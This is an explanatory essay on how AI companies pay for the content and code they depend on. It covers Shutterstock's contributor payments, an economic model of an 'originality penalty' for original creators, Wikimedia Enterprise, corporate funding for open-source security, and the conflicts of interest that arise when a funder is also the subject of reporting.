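Shutterstock, the picture library, pays contributors by volume: each receives money from its AI licensing revenue in proportion to how much of their work it supplies. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) warns that such a scheme can encourage people to submit AI-made material in bulk if there is no reliable way to detect it. If newsrooms were paid this way, one that published a thousand generated articles a week would collect more than one that published a single investigation a month.

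### Why original work loses in a data market

In a model by Dai and colleagues, strong copyright does not solve the problem even if AI companies must buy every work they train on, and original creators lose the most.

Each creator's work is an estimate of the best answer to some question, with two kinds of error. One is the creator's own, which shrinks with effort. The other comes from trends or prejudices that many creators share. The parameter β measures how much of the shared error a work contains, so it is high for a rewritten press release and close to zero for an exclusive investigation.

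A single AI company buys all the work and offers each creator a price p per unit of effort. Effort h costs the creator (c/2)h², so each additional unit costs more than the last. The creator stops when the next unit costs as much as it pays, at h = p/c.

Each unit of effort by an original creator adds the same amount to the AI's accuracy, valued here at 1. Another unit costs the creator ch, where h is the effort supplied so far and c sets how quickly that cost rises. The best overall outcome is for the creator to continue until another unit costs 1, at h = 1/c. But to get more effort, the company has to raise the price it pays for every unit. It pays ch² in total, so another unit costs it 2ch, and it stops at h = 1/(2c), half the best level. If c is 0.1, the creator supplies 5 units of effort instead of 10.

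The company also buys less than the best amount of work from imitators, but the shortfall is smaller. Imitators' work overlaps, so the first account of an event is valuable but the tenth adds almost nothing. When the company buys less of this work, the value of the next unit rises quickly, so the company doesn't cut far. In a large market of identical imitators, effort is about 79% of the best level.

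The paper calls this difference the "originality penalty". It means that original creators fall further short of what would be best, not that they get a lower price per unit. A newsroom with high fixed costs might not be able to operate at half scale.

The penalty grows if the company cannot tell original work from imitation and has to pay one price for both. Suppose that price attracts nine imitators for each original creator, and the company already has so much imitative work that more of it is worthless. Only one in ten units it buys is then useful, so it will offer at most a tenth of a useful unit's value per unit. Original creators with better options leave, and in the model the AI's accuracy cannot rise past a certain level, however much imitative work the company buys.

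The paper proposes an intermediary, similar to the societies that collect royalties for musicians, which would bargain for all creators and pay each according to what their work adds. This assumes that the intermediary can measure each contribution, which nobody can yet do well for large AI models. The paper's economic model also has only one buyer, and competition between AI companies should weaken the penalty. But the economic model counts only what work adds to an AI's answers. It leaves out the lives saved by the probation reforms, so even its best outcome would pay too little for investigations.

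### Wikimedia Enterprise

The Wikimedia Foundation cannot charge for Wikipedia's text, because the text's licence lets anyone copy and reuse it. Since 2021 it has sold faster and more reliable delivery through Wikimedia Enterprise. Customers get complete copies, a live feed of changes and a guarantee that the service will stay up. Google was an early customer, and in January 2026 the Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers too.

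The service brought in about $8 million in the year to June 2025, roughly 4 percent of the Foundation's revenue and more than twice what it spends on internet hosting. But a customer will pay no more than it would cost to copy and clean up the pages itself, so the price reflects convenience and is a poor measure of what the encyclopedia is worth to an AI company.

Supporters say that heavy users should pay for the servers they strain, and that everyone else can still download the text for free. Some volunteers object that they wrote an encyclopedia for the public and are now supplying some of the richest companies in the world. Engineers could also start to put paying customers' requests ahead of editors' tools, or donors could decide that the AI companies can pay instead. The Foundation has said it will keep the service below 30 percent of its revenue. The service is currently small enough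 that losing every customer would hurt less than a bad year for donations, and the money does not directly address the shortage of experienced editors.

### Company money for open-source security

Technology companies depend on open-source code more directly than on news, and some have begun to pay for the code's security. In 2022, Microsoft and Google started Alpha-Omega, a fund run through the Linux Foundation, with $5 million. The fund has paid for a full-time security developer at the Python Software Foundation, which looks after Python, one of the most widely used programming languages.

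GitHub, which Microsoft owns, launched its Secure Open Source Fund in 2024. It gives each selected project $10,000 and a three-week security course. GitHub reported that the first 71 projects had fixed more than 1,100 faults found by its scanning tool. That is about $650 per fault, which is cheap, but GitHub had no comparison group, and the maintainers might have fixed some of the faults anyway.

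AI companies have added larger sums as their models have found more flaws. In March 2026 a group including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and a related foundation, partly to help maintainers handle AI-generated reports. A month later, alongside Project Glasswing, Anthropic announced $4 million in donations and up to $100 million in free use of its models. The free use mostly helps find flaws, while the donations can pay people to fix them.

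If each flaw took seven hours to check and repair, the $12.5 million would cover the 4,866 that Anthropic had reported and not marked fixed, as well as the 30,000 or so further findings it claimed. The first group would occupy about 20 engineers for a year and cost $1.7 million at the survey's rate, and the second would use up most of the rest. But a hired engineer who has never seen a package would need more than seven hours to check a flaw in it, and the people who could do it in that time are spread across thousands of projects. So far, companies have reported how much they give more often than what happened to the backlog.

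### When the payer is also the subject

Reporters investigate Google, Meta and OpenAI, so these payments create a conflict of interest. Canada's arrangement handles it fairly well. Google pays one sum and the collective divides it largely by newsroom size, so Google cannot punish an outlet for a critical story. A private licence lets the AI company choose its partners and decide whether to renew. Australia's new law falls between the two, because the levy is fixed but the platform picks which publishers to sign with.

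The Argentine study of government advertising has no counterpart for AI licences, and the secrecy of those licences would make one difficult. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 and licensed its work to Amazon in 2025, so one licence does not silence a publisher with other income. The Reuters Institute disclosed its Google funding in an article that also reported Canadian editors' complaints about who had received Google's money.

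Technology companies have done more visible damage by suddenly withdrawing money or services than by interfering with the institutions they support. Meta ended its deals with Australian publishers, its news links in Canada and its contracts with American fact-checkers when they no longer suited it. A funder can also gain influence by being the only one left. The Python Software Foundation turned down a $1.5 million US government grant in 2025 because its terms restricted diversity programmes, and a few months later Anthropic promised it the same amount over two years. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, could publish an unfavourable review of Anthropic's free scanner partly because curl's maintainers earn their living from support contracts.
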